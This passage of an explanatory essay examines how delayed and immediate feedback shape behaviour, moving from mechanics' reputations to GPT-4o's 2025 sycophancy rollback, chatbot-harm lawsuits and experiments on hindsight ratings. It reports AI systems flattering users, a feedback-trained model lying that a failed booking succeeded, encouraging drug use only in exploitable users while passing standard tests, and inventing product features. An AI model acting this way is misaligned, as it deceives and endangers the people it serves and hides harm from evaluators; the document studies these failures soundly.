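But a shared record can make an honest mechanic look dishonest after a run of badly worn cars. Ely and Välimäki (2003), in *Bad Reputation*, showed that mechanics' fear of looking dishonest can destroy the whole trade. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, gives a simple version of the argument. Every car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. The customer gains $u$ from the right repair and loses $w$, which is larger than $u$, from the wrong one. Most mechanics are honest, meaning that they gain and lose exactly what the customer does.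 A few are cheats who replace every engine. Each customer comes only once, and sees which repairs the mechanic did before but not whether they were necessary.

A mechanic who does the same repair on every car is right half the time, which gives the customer an average of $(u-w)/2$, a loss. If $p$ is the chance that the mechanic will choose the repair that the car needs, the customer goes ahead only if

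$$p\,u + (1-p)\,\frac{u-w}{2} \ge 0, \quad\text{or}\quad p \ge \frac{w-u}{w+u}$$

Suppose $u$ is 1 and $w$ is 2, so $p$ must be at least one third. Suppose also that one mechanic in a hundred is a cheat. An honest mechanic replaces half of all engines and a cheat replaces all of them, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is a cheat. After seven replacements in a row, those odds have risen from 1 to 99 to 128 to 99, and the chance that the mechanic is honest is 44 percent. After eight, the chance is 28 percent, which is below the one third that customers require, so nobody will come again. But a single tune-up would prove the mechanic honest, because cheats never do one.

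Now suppose an honest mechanic has replaced seven engines in a row and the next car really does need a new engine. Replacing it brings a gain of 1 and ends the business. Doing a useless tune-up costs 2 but secures all future customers, each worth 1. If each customer counts $\delta$ times as much as the one before, the mechanic prefers the tune-up when

$$-w + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,u > u, \quad\text{or}\quad \delta > \frac{u+w}{2u+w} = \frac{3}{4}$$

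A mechanic who cares enough about future business will therefore do the wrong repair. The eighth customer can foresee that, whatever the car needs, an honest mechanic will do a tune-up and a cheat will replace the engine. The customer expects to lose half a point either way, and so stays at home.

The seventh replacement would then end the business, so the mechanic will avoid it in the same way, and the seventh customer stays at home too. The same reasoning applies to the sixth customer, the fifth and so on back to the first, so nobody ever hires the mechanic, even though 99 mechanics in 100 are honest. A mechanic about to retire, with no future business to protect, would have done the right repair.

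This version assumes that customers always hire a mechanic they know to be honest. Without that assumption, some trade can survive, but Ely and Välimäki proved that the value of that trade to an honest mechanic shrinks towards zero as the mechanic becomes more patient.

### What it takes to avoid the collapse

Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, worked out which assumptions produce this result. Customers must be free to stay away, since a mechanic with no customers can't prove he is honest. Any way of working that would attract customers must also sometimes look suspicious, as honest engine replacements do. The problem would disappear if customers could see how the mechanic chose a repair as well as the repair itself, or if an honest mechanic could give customers a sum of money large enough that a cheat would not do the same.

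Some mechanics might do the right repair regardless of how it affects their reputation. In the example, customers would always come if at least a third of mechanics did this. A smaller share might not help. When both these mechanics and the cheats are rare, trade continues only if these mechanics vastly outnumber the cheats.

Ely and colleagues also considered what happens if customers later learn whether earlier repairs worked. This information does not save the trade if it is even slightly unreliable. But their proof concerns extremely patient mechanics, so fairly accurate information might still help ordinary ones.

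The model's customers never return, but Ely and Välimäki showed that the losses can be avoided when everyone involved has long-run interests. A customer who expects to need many repairs has a reason to risk one bad visit to find out whether the mechanic is honest. However, Deb, Pai and Mitchell, in *Bad Reputation in Relational Contracting*, studied an expert who wants to keep a client for as long as possible, and found that concern for reputation can still cause serious inefficiency.

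People in experiments behave better than the theory predicts. In *Is Reputation Good or Bad?*, Grosskopf and Sarin (2010) varied whether customers could see a player's past choices, and found that reputation seldom did harm but also helped less than theory suggests. When players' concern for their reputation conflicted with their concern for the other person, they usually put the other person first. The complete collapse is therefore unlikely in real garages, but a milder form seems plausible. A mechanic with several expensive repairs on record may hesitate to recommend another one, even when it is necessary.

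### Online sellers and rising ratings

Online ratings let strangers share the kind of information that used to circulate in small communities. Arbel (2024) describes the resulting optimism, including the argument that well-informed customers make regulation unnecessary. There is good evidence that ratings matter for goods that buyers can judge on arrival. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) had an established eBay dealer sell matched lots of vintage postcards under his usual name and under new accounts. Buyers paid about 8 percent more when they saw the established name. Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010) found that eBay sellers' sales dropped after their first negative rating, and that sellers tended to get more negative ratings than usual just before they left the site. One explanation is that sellers take less care once they have no future sales to protect.

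Such a premium encourages sellers to keep customers happy, but it also gives customers a reason to rate generously. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden studied a large online market for freelance work, where clients' public ratings rose over the years by more than better work could explain. Clients gave high scores to avoid damaging freelancers' prospects, and as the average rose, even a good score became damaging. Clients were more candid in private feedback, but those scores also began to rise after the platform started showing summaries of them to future clients.

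In the first section's inequality, a larger loss $L$ from a bad rating can therefore reduce $q$, the chance that anyone reports the problem. A platform that punishes sellers more severely for bad ratings may get fewer honest ratings.

Sellers can also tamper with their own records. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) models sellers who can easily erase evidence of bad behavior. A short clean record then proves little, so a seller has to behave well for a long time before benefiting from it. A dishonest seller who stays in business long enough eventually benefits from a good record, but by then what the seller gave up to build it nearly cancels the gain.

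Ratings can still help people choose a garage. *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices* reports a field experiment on whether customers benefit from reading reviews or from diagnosing the fault themselves online. ServiceMag's *Why Customers Who 'Already Know What's Wrong' Pay More*, a trade-press account of what appears to be the same experiment, reports that reviews recommended by Yelp helped customers find good garages with fair prices, but that reviews Yelp had filtered out were misleading. Even customers who don't know whether a repair was necessary can report what it cost, so others can compare prices.

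### Satisfied callers who leave

Companies often ask customers to rate a support call as soon as it ends. They can also check whether the customer calls again about the same problem or later closes the account. *Stop Trying to Delight Your Customers* (Dixon, Freeman and Toman, 2010) reports a survey of more than 75,000 people who had contacted customer service. About a fifth of the satisfied customers said they intended to leave the company, while more than a quarter of the dissatisfied said they intended to stay. A good rating was therefore an unreliable sign of loyalty, although these were stated intentions and some people who plan to leave never do.

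Dixon and colleagues recommended making customers' problems easier to resolve, especially by reducing the need to call back. A repeat call is a useful late signal because it usually comes within days and the company can trace it to the earlier call. But the company can also reduce repeat calls by hiding its phone number, and a customer who gives up looks the same in the records as one whose problem is solved.

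The loss of a customer is harder to hide, but the reason for it is harder to determine. People leave because they move or find a lower price, and unhappy customers may stay because they have signed a two-year contract. A company that assumes every returning customer is satisfied can make the same mistake as a chatbot developer who assumes that users return because the replies helped them.

### What returning customers can and cannot police

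Returning customers are good at punishing faults that they notice soon and can blame on one seller, such as stale bread, a damaged parcel or a repair that fails within a week. The threat of losing their business is strongest when the seller earns enough from each customer to want to keep them, and the customer can use another seller.

Customers are much worse at detecting unnecessary work. Most also miss rare dangers such as a dirty kitchen, because they may eat there for years without falling ill. Shared records can reveal some of these problems, but an inspector or a second mechanic with no repair to sell can look for them directly. Customers are least useful as a check when the harm falls on somebody else. For example, a driver whose polluting car passes its inspection has good reason to return to the same garage.

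## ChatGPT's April 2025 update and the thumbs-up signal

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, then withdrew it within days because it had become excessively flattering. The company published two accounts of what went wrong, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on April 29 and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on May 2.

The update changed GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. Users soon complained. Tangermann's *OpenAI Says It's Identified Why ChatGPT Became a Groveling Sycophant* describes a user who claimed to have saved a toaster instead of three cows and two cats. ChatGPT told the user that this was "not 'wrong'" but "revealing." By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That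 night it changed the *system prompt*, the hidden instructions that accompany every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

### Why the launch went ahead

OpenAI's checks on the update included offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, and an A/B test. The offline results generally looked good. The A/B test gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage with other people's. The test users liked it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reported that they were also more likely to come back to it daily.

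OpenAI wrote that some staff who tested the model before launch by talking to it found its behavior slightly "off," but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. However, three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this update. Although OpenAI had published guidelines against flattery by the model, its launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

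OpenAI's managers had to weigh good user responses against the unease of a few colleagues. They launched the update because users had responded well, a decision the company later called "the wrong call." The A/B test was a weak safeguard because it partly repeated the training signal. A model that has learned to collect thumbs-up clicks will tend to do well on a test that counts them, much as a lenient lecturer will do well if the university checks student ratings with a second student survey.

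### What OpenAI knew and what it suspected

OpenAI was not certain which change had caused the flattery. The update combined new ways of using feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward based on thumbs data. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check," and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift.

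Memory's role was even less certain. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The simplest way to settle such questions is to retrain the model with one change left out and compare the results. OpenAI published no such comparison and did not explain what the primary signal was or how much weight the thumbs data had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later reported that OpenAI had reached a firmer conclusion internally, that it had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

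The claim that several harmless-looking changes could add up to a harmful one is easy to believe. Suppose that the starting model is equally likely to give a candid reply and a flattering one, and that the candid reply leads by $\Delta$ points in total reward. With the training formula in the first section, the model that makes the best trade-off between reward and drift gives the flattering reply with probability

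$$P(\text{flattering}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\Delta/\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Say that $\beta$ is 0.4, that the candid reply starts with a lead of 2 points, and that each of three changes cuts the lead by 0.8. The numbers are invented.

| Changes included | Lead of the candid reply | Flattering replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.7% |
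| One | 1.2 | 5% |
| Two | 0.4 | 27% |
| All three | −0.4 | 73% |

Engineers who tested each change alone would see flattery rise to at most about 5 percent of replies, and might accept that in return for improvements elsewhere, but when all three changes are combined, most replies are flattering.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a more general condition. Training harder against a fixed reward increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the starting model's high-scoring replies. Because raters tend to prefer agreement, thumbs ratings could well create that condition, but only OpenAI has the data needed to check whether they did in GPT-4o.

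The system prompt is another possible cause. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback. By this account, the earlier one told the model to match the user's "vibe" and tone. OpenAI's first emergency measure was to change the system prompt, so the company evidently thought that instructions could reduce the flattery, but they could do so even if the earlier prompt hadn't caused it.

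The thumbs reward also can't explain all of ChatGPT's sycophancy, because the version OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. It dated from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained publicly that "the last couple of" updates had been too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't restore an earlier version because it didn't want to lose the March version's gains in math, science and coding.

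OpenAI may already have been training on users' preferences before the April update. In its first account, it described thumbs data as a routine part of shaping its models, and in its second, it described an additional reward that came with this update. The Wall Street Journal, in a passage quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, reported that GPT-4o had learned from users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. If some of that training came before April, the update increased an existing pressure to produce replies that users preferred.

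Sycophancy can also arise before developers train a model on ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured it at successive stages of training in several families of open models. The largest increase generally came during *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. One form, accepting the user's framing of a problem, was already common before that stage. GPT-4o's training may have gone differently, but a model like these could still be sycophantic if it were trained without thumbs data.

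### Was the feedback too short-term?

In its first account, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to change how it collected and used feedback so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction."

This diagnosis has some merit. Someone who enjoys a chatbot's compliments at first may find them grating after a week of constant praise, and a rating collected at the end of that week might have picked that up. But the test users also came back more often to the flattering version. A return visit the next day is a later signal than a click, and it favored the same behavior, so waiting longer was not enough by itself to expose the problem. Months of data might have looked different, since the test may have been too short for the novelty to wear off.

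"Long-term user satisfaction" could mean that a user is still using ChatGPT in six months, is still pleased with it, or is better off because of it. If the chatbot encourages someone to put their savings into a hopeless business, that person could meet the first two definitions for quite a while.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said that the company had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. OpenAI said it cared less about time spent than about whether people did what they had come to do. It also tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that people come back to a useful product. The post doesn't explain how OpenAI measures long-term usefulness or whether the results affect training. As of late 2026, there appears to be no public evidence that a measure of long-term satisfaction serves as a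 training reward.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, it reported 37.3 percent fewer inaccurate claims than an earlier model in difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Some of those users may have discovered the error only after acting on it, so the flags may include some late evidence. But the figure only compares two models on a set of conversations, so we can't tell from it whether OpenAI used the flags in training.

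Return visits remained a business target. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

OpenAI argues that its interests match its users' because people will keep paying for a chatbot that helps them. The same incentive keeps bakers honest, but the argument holds best where users can tell good help from bad. A month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT gives a reason to doubt it, because the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. MIT Media Lab stresses that this is a correlation, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more.

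### What public complaint can correct

Public complaints worked quickly in April. They were closer to a second immediate rating than to a fully delayed signal, because people could judge the replies without waiting to see how the advice turned out. When ChatGPT told a user that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential, anyone who saw the reply could recognise it as flattery. The people who complained compared replies in public and were more critical than the average test user.

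They also depended on the flattery being crude and reaching everybody in the same week. In March, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, and OpenAI's strategy chief later described the emails as an early warning. The emails did not lead to a rollback, and when OpenAI withdrew the April update a month later, it restored the March version.

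Users can also protest against a less sycophantic model. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, and OpenAI listed reduced sycophancy among its improvements. Some users found the new model cold and felt that they had lost a friend. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI later prepared to retire GPT-4o, a small group begged Altman to keep it. By then, the company had taken people's liking for GPT-4o's warmth into account in developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A chatbot can be warm without being sycophantic, so this wasn't necessarily a step backwards. But outcry pushes a company towards what its most vocal users want, which may not be good for them.

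### Lawsuits against OpenAI and Character.AI

Lawsuits are closer to the late signals doctors face, because they concern what happened to someone after the conversations. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before his death that April, sued OpenAI for wrongful death. He died about two weeks before OpenAI released the update it later withdrew, so that update can't have been the cause. Seven more suits followed in November. According to the Japanese incident tracker 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう ("Let's remember who did what"), their central allegation is that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was excessively sycophantic and manipulative.

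In June 2026, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026), and the legal group Tech Justice Law announced three more suits in October. The tracker also lists a suit that eight American states filed that month over harm to children.

By December, 33 cases were before one San Francisco judge, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a service, as OpenAI argues, or a product, as the families argue. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took reasonable care, whereas a customer harmed by a service usually has to prove negligence. The families argue that putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety was a defect in ChatGPT's design. In July, Digitalic's *Sycophancy*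 (2026) described the Raine case as heading for a jury, but in December KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* still presented it as an open question whether the law could hold the company responsible.

Character.AI, whose users chat with companion characters created mostly by other users, has been through a longer version of the same process. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024, alleging that its chatbots had led to the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The parties have since settled (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*), but other families had also sued by then. The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, blaming high costs, possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*).

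Investors valued Character.AI at more than $1 billion in 2023. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of over $50 million and an opening offer of $20 million. Lawsuits therefore probably contributed to the collapse, but the product cost so much to run that the company might have failed without them.

The loss $L$ in the first section's inequality restrains a company only if it falls on the people who made the decisions. Character.AI's founders had returned to Google in a $2.7 billion deal weeks before Garcia sued them, Google and the company. A bankrupt company can't pay more than it has, and bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against it. Whoever buys the business can still face the threat of losses. State attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address unresolved safety and privacy problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI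 Bankruptcy* (2026).

Chatbot conversations often survive word for word, which makes it easier to establish what advice a person received than it is in malpractice claims, though not whether the advice caused the harm. Delay is a bigger problem than it is with doctors. A surgeon sued after three years may still be operating in much the same way, but OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as its default model in the same month that Raine's parents filed their suit.

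### How a lawsuit could change a model

A judgment for damages affects a model's behavior only if the company decides to change the model. Many of the changes OpenAI made in 2025 were to the service around the model. It added break reminders and alerts for parents, began searching conversations for signs of self-harm, and planned age checks.

OpenAI also changed the model. In October 2025 it released an update developed with more than 170 mental health experts, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) credits the update with reducing undesirable responses to people in distress by 65 to 80 percent. The company had also asked more than 90 doctors to help write rubrics for judging long conversations. Lawsuits don't fully explain these changes, since OpenAI's safety staff were working on the problems before Raine's parents sued. But any late signal can affect training in the same way. People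 learn from a death or a complaint that a certain kind of reply is dangerous and write a test for it, and the model then loses points for such replies during training.

This can correct a model even though the score still arrives as soon as the reply ends, because the score now reflects something people learned from earlier cases. The method works only for harms that somebody has noticed and described, and it works less well when no single reply looks bad. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford whose lab tested GPT-5, found that it detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o did but could not pick up harmful patterns across a longer conversation.

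### Harms that nobody reports

A dangerous reply may please the person who receives it. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a recent case in which parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to come off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. She could easily have given a clear, well-organised schedule a thumbs-up when she received it. The harm came to light because she died and her parents connected her death with the chatbot.

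Most people who come to harm probably leave less of a record. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07 percent of users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. Many of them would have been ill anyway, but if ChatGPT made matters worse for only one in a hundred, that would still be 5,600 people. Even if all 33 of the San Francisco lawsuits came from this group, they would represent about 0.6 percent of it. The New York Times looked for such cases and found nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT.

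Milder harms are even less likely to lead to a complaint. A user might stay in a bad job because the chatbot keeps offering comfort, or fall out with a sister after the chatbot repeatedly agrees that she is being unreasonable. No court would award damages for either, and the user may never suspect that the chatbot played a part. In the same analysis, 0.15 percent of users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These users are more likely to protest when OpenAI retires a model than to complain about what it told them.

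## Experiments that let people rate advice after seeing the result

Someone who gives a chatbot's advice a thumbs-up might change their mind after acting on it. A developer could ask for the rating later, but users may need weeks to learn the outcome, and it would be wrong to let people come to harm to train a chatbot. Some researchers have therefore simulated the consequences and asked for a *hindsight rating*, which the rater gives after seeing the real or simulated outcome.

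### What approval at the end of a conversation teaches

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed what can go wrong when users rate advice before seeing the result. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that had already been through safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, mostly played by the same model. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot on the best-rated and worst-rated ones, then ran another round.

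In some conversations a user asked for help booking a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. A real traveller would learn of the error at the airport, long after clicking thumbs up. In other conversations users wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal, and the chatbot learned to give it. Both behaviors appeared within a few rounds.

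Most people probably wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues also ran a version in which only 2 percent of users did. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from clues about their character and encouraged only them, and it gave everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. An A/B test like the one OpenAI ran before ChatGPT's April 2025 update could easily miss such harm too, because 98 percent of users would get sensible advice.

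Screening the training data helped only partly. When another language model removed harmful conversations before each training round, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of them, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

The researchers designed the simulated users to be exploitable, so we can't infer from the experiments how often real users reward such behavior. The booking example is the most realistic, because users can't fairly rate a result they can't see.

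### The user's forecast and the actual outcome

A rater who judges advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself can influence that prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this gives a chatbot in training an incentive to raise people's hopes. Their remedy is reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which raters see a simulated outcome before they rate the advice.

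They start from what happens to the user after the conversation. If $r_t$ is how well things go at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight, the user's utility over $N$ steps is

$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{N} \gamma^t r_t$$

Let $s$ be a possible state of the world, such as which televisions in a shop really have 8K resolution, and let $z$ be the user's state of mind when the conversation ends. Write $EU(s, z)$ for the average utility if the world is in state $s$ and the user acts on $z$. The *foresight value* is the utility that the user expects:

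$$V_{\text{fore}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{s \sim b(z)}\big[EU(s, z)\big]$$

Here $b(z)$ is the user's belief about the world, which depends on what the chatbot has just said. The *hindsight value* replaces that belief with the prediction $w$ of a *world model*, a model that predicts what would happen:

$$V_{\text{hind}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{s \sim w}\big[EU(s, z)\big]$$

The user's state of mind $z$ still appears in the hindsight value, because good advice works by changing what the user does. But the chatbot's reply can no longer change the predicted result of a given action. If the world model is a language model, the developers can ensure this by leaving the conversation out of its prompt.

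Suppose a customer needs an 8K television and the shop has none. Liang and colleagues score a suitable purchase at the lowest available price as 1, an unsuitable purchase as −1 and no purchase as 0. If the chatbot admits that nothing is suitable, the customer leaves, and both the expected score (the foresight value) and the actual score (the hindsight value) are 0. If it claims that one set has 8K and the customer is 95 percent sure of this, the customer buys it. The foresight value is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9, and the hindsight value is −1. The lie therefore scores higher than the honest answer when the chatbot is trained on the foresight value, but lower when it is trained on the hindsight value.

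### What the theorem covers

A proof in the paper's appendix deals with how far ahead raters need to see. It assumes that $r_t$ always lies between a minimum $r_{\min}$ and a maximum $r_{\max}$, that $\gamma$ is below 1, and that both of the outcomes being compared started from the same information. It also assumes that raters choose according to a version of the formula in the first section, in which a larger difference in utility makes them more likely to pick the better outcome. If $D$ is the true difference in utility, $\beta$ is how reliably raters respond to it and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, then a rater who sees $N$ steps ahead prefers the first outcome with a probability in the range

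$$\sigma\!\left(\beta\left(D \pm \frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}\right)\right)$$

The fraction is the most that the unseen steps could add to or subtract from the difference. If $\gamma = 0.9$, $\beta = 1$, $D = 1$ and the gap between the best and worst step is 1, a rater who saw everything would choose the better outcome 73 percent of the time. With 10 steps of hindsight, the unseen steps could change the difference by up to 3.1, so the probability of choosing the better outcome could be anywhere from 11 to 98 percent. With 50 steps, it must be between 72 and 74 percent.

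The guarantee depends heavily on the discount. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a harm at step 51 counts for less than half a percent of the same harm today, so under this formula raters can ignore it. Such a steep discount would be a poor assumption for advice whose worst effects come late, such as advice about smoking or pensions.

The theorem also doesn't cover the paper's most interesting claim, that hindsight works even when the outcomes come from the AI's own world model. It covers incomplete outcomes, not wrong ones. Liang and colleagues treat ordinary RLHF as the case $N = 0$, in which the rater sees no outcome, so the theorem doesn't describe a rater whom the chatbot has misled either. They support the use of simulated outcomes with a less formal argument, that the chatbot can't influence the simulation by what it tells the user.

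### A chatbot that sells televisions

Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that advised people about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each conversation the customer had three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot had access to a table that marked every feature as present, absent or unspecified, but the customer had to ask about them.

The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and gave the ratings. The simulated customer visited two shops, talked to the chatbot in each, decided what to buy and then said which service was better. In the immediate version, it chose the better service straight after the conversations. In the main hindsight version, which Liang and colleagues call *partial hindsight*, it first learned whether the product it had bought met its requirement.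 They collected 10,000 comparisons for training on each task.

In one test the customer needed an 8K television at the lowest price. Options A and C both had 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438. Option B cost $1,010, but the table didn't list its resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that B "still has an 8K resolution," and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C. In another test no television had 8K. The first chatbot said that two of them did, and the second said that none was suitable.

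The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1. The training methods are DPO, which trains the chatbot directly on the recorded comparisons, and PPO, which fits a reward model and uses it to score new replies that the chatbot keeps producing during training.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
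| DPO, hindsight ratings | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight ratings | 0.41 | 0.18 |

With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell, as Goodhart's law predicts. Utility fell further with PPO than with DPO, probably because the chatbot could keep trying new replies and find more ways to raise its reward model score. Hindsight ratings made utility positive but left it well below 1. Some of that shortfall was unavoidable, since utility was 0 at best for customers whose requirements no product could meet.

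Training on shopping conversations also changed scores on unrelated tests. On a set of tests for made-up information, Llama-3-8B averaged 44 percent before training, 43 percent after training on immediate ratings and 50 percent after training with hindsight. The effect on sycophancy was much smaller. The share of answers that shifted with the user's stated preferences was 68.5 percent before training, 70.0 percent after immediate ratings and 66.7 percent after hindsight. So a chatbot that has learned not to invent product features may still tend to agree with people.

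### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people in the United States to try the finished chatbots. Each person received one of ten shopping tasks with a fixed requirement, such as 8K resolution. Half the participants used a version of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained with hindsight. Participants could ask the chatbot about the feature and the price, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

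| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots looked equally good on first ratings alone. First ratings were correlated with true utility among people who used the hindsight-trained chatbot, but not detectably among those who used the other one. This suggests that immediate ratings can be fairly informative until somebody trains a chatbot to raise them.

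The reported p-values for the differences in the second ratings and in true utility, about 4 in 100 million, overstate the certainty. The researchers prepared the chatbots' replies in advance, so the ten people who used the same chatbot for the same task received the same answers. This makes the study closer to a comparison of ten pairs of conversations than of 200 independent ones. The gaps are still large, and the hindsight-trained chatbot did consistently better across the tasks.

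These shoppers only tested the chatbots, and all the training ratings came from Llama-3.1-70B. To check that the model was a reasonable stand-in for people, Liang and colleagues showed each of ten training scenarios to 30 people, and the model's preferred shop matched the majority's choice in all ten. That is encouraging, but ten matches out of ten are also compatible with a true match rate as low as 69 percent.

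### Results that are easy to check

The median participant finished the whole study in less than five minutes, so the "later" rating came almost immediately. Nobody spent their own money or had to live with the television. The result was also easy to judge, since a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. This makes the television an experience good, like bread (see the section on repair shops). Much of the advice people ask chatbots for is closer to a credence good, which they can't judge well even afterwards.

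Liang and colleagues report a failure that shows the difference. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them and cost $950 and $770. Option C cost $584, with no information about its racks. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that C had adjustable racks. The one trained with hindsight said that A was the only suitable option and left out B, so the customer paid $180 too much.

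A customer rating that reply in hindsight would not mark it down, because they learn that the dishwasher has adjustable racks, as promised, and never hear about option B. Similarly, those of the 200 shoppers who bought nothing received no further information, so they could not find out whether a chatbot had wrongly put them off a suitable product.

A fuller simulation, which Liang and colleagues call *oracle hindsight*, can fix this by telling the simulated customer everything about all three products before the customer gives a rating. That is possible when every fact is in a table, but nobody can look up what would have happened if a user had taken the other job.

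### When the world model is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the world model do limited damage because they don't depend on what the chatbot says. A chatbot can't talk the simulation into giving a television 8K resolution. But it can still influence what the user does, and the world model may be more wrong about some actions than others. If $V(a)$ is the true value of action $a$ and $e(a)$ is the world model's error, the simulated value is

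$$\hat{V}(a) = V(a) + e(a)$$

When a rater compares two replies, the world model's errors cancel out only if they are the same for every action. Suppose repaying a loan early is worth 0.1 to a user and investing in a friend's business is worth −0.2, but the world model overestimates the value of investing by 0.5 and so puts it at 0.3. Training will then favor replies that lead people to invest, and those replies need not contain any false statements. Hindsight simulation removes the reward for misleading the user about outcomes, but a chatbot can still exploit mistakes in the simulation.

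The most obvious danger is that the chatbot and the world model make the same mistakes. Liang and colleagues tested this by replacing the much larger world model with the chatbot's own underlying model, Llama-2-7B. With PPO, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, even though the smaller model simulated outcomes less accurately. This is a mild test, however, because a model can read from a table whether a product has a feature. Its reading errors are likely to be fairly random and to average out over 10,000 comparisons. Errors would not average out if a model had wrongly learned that two medicines are safe together, because it would recommend the combination and then simulate a healthy patient every time.

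Raters see the conversation as well as the simulated outcome, so a charming reply may still get a somewhat higher rating. This probably matters little when the outcome is a plain yes or no, but a rater may well interpret an ambiguous outcome more kindly after a pleasant conversation.

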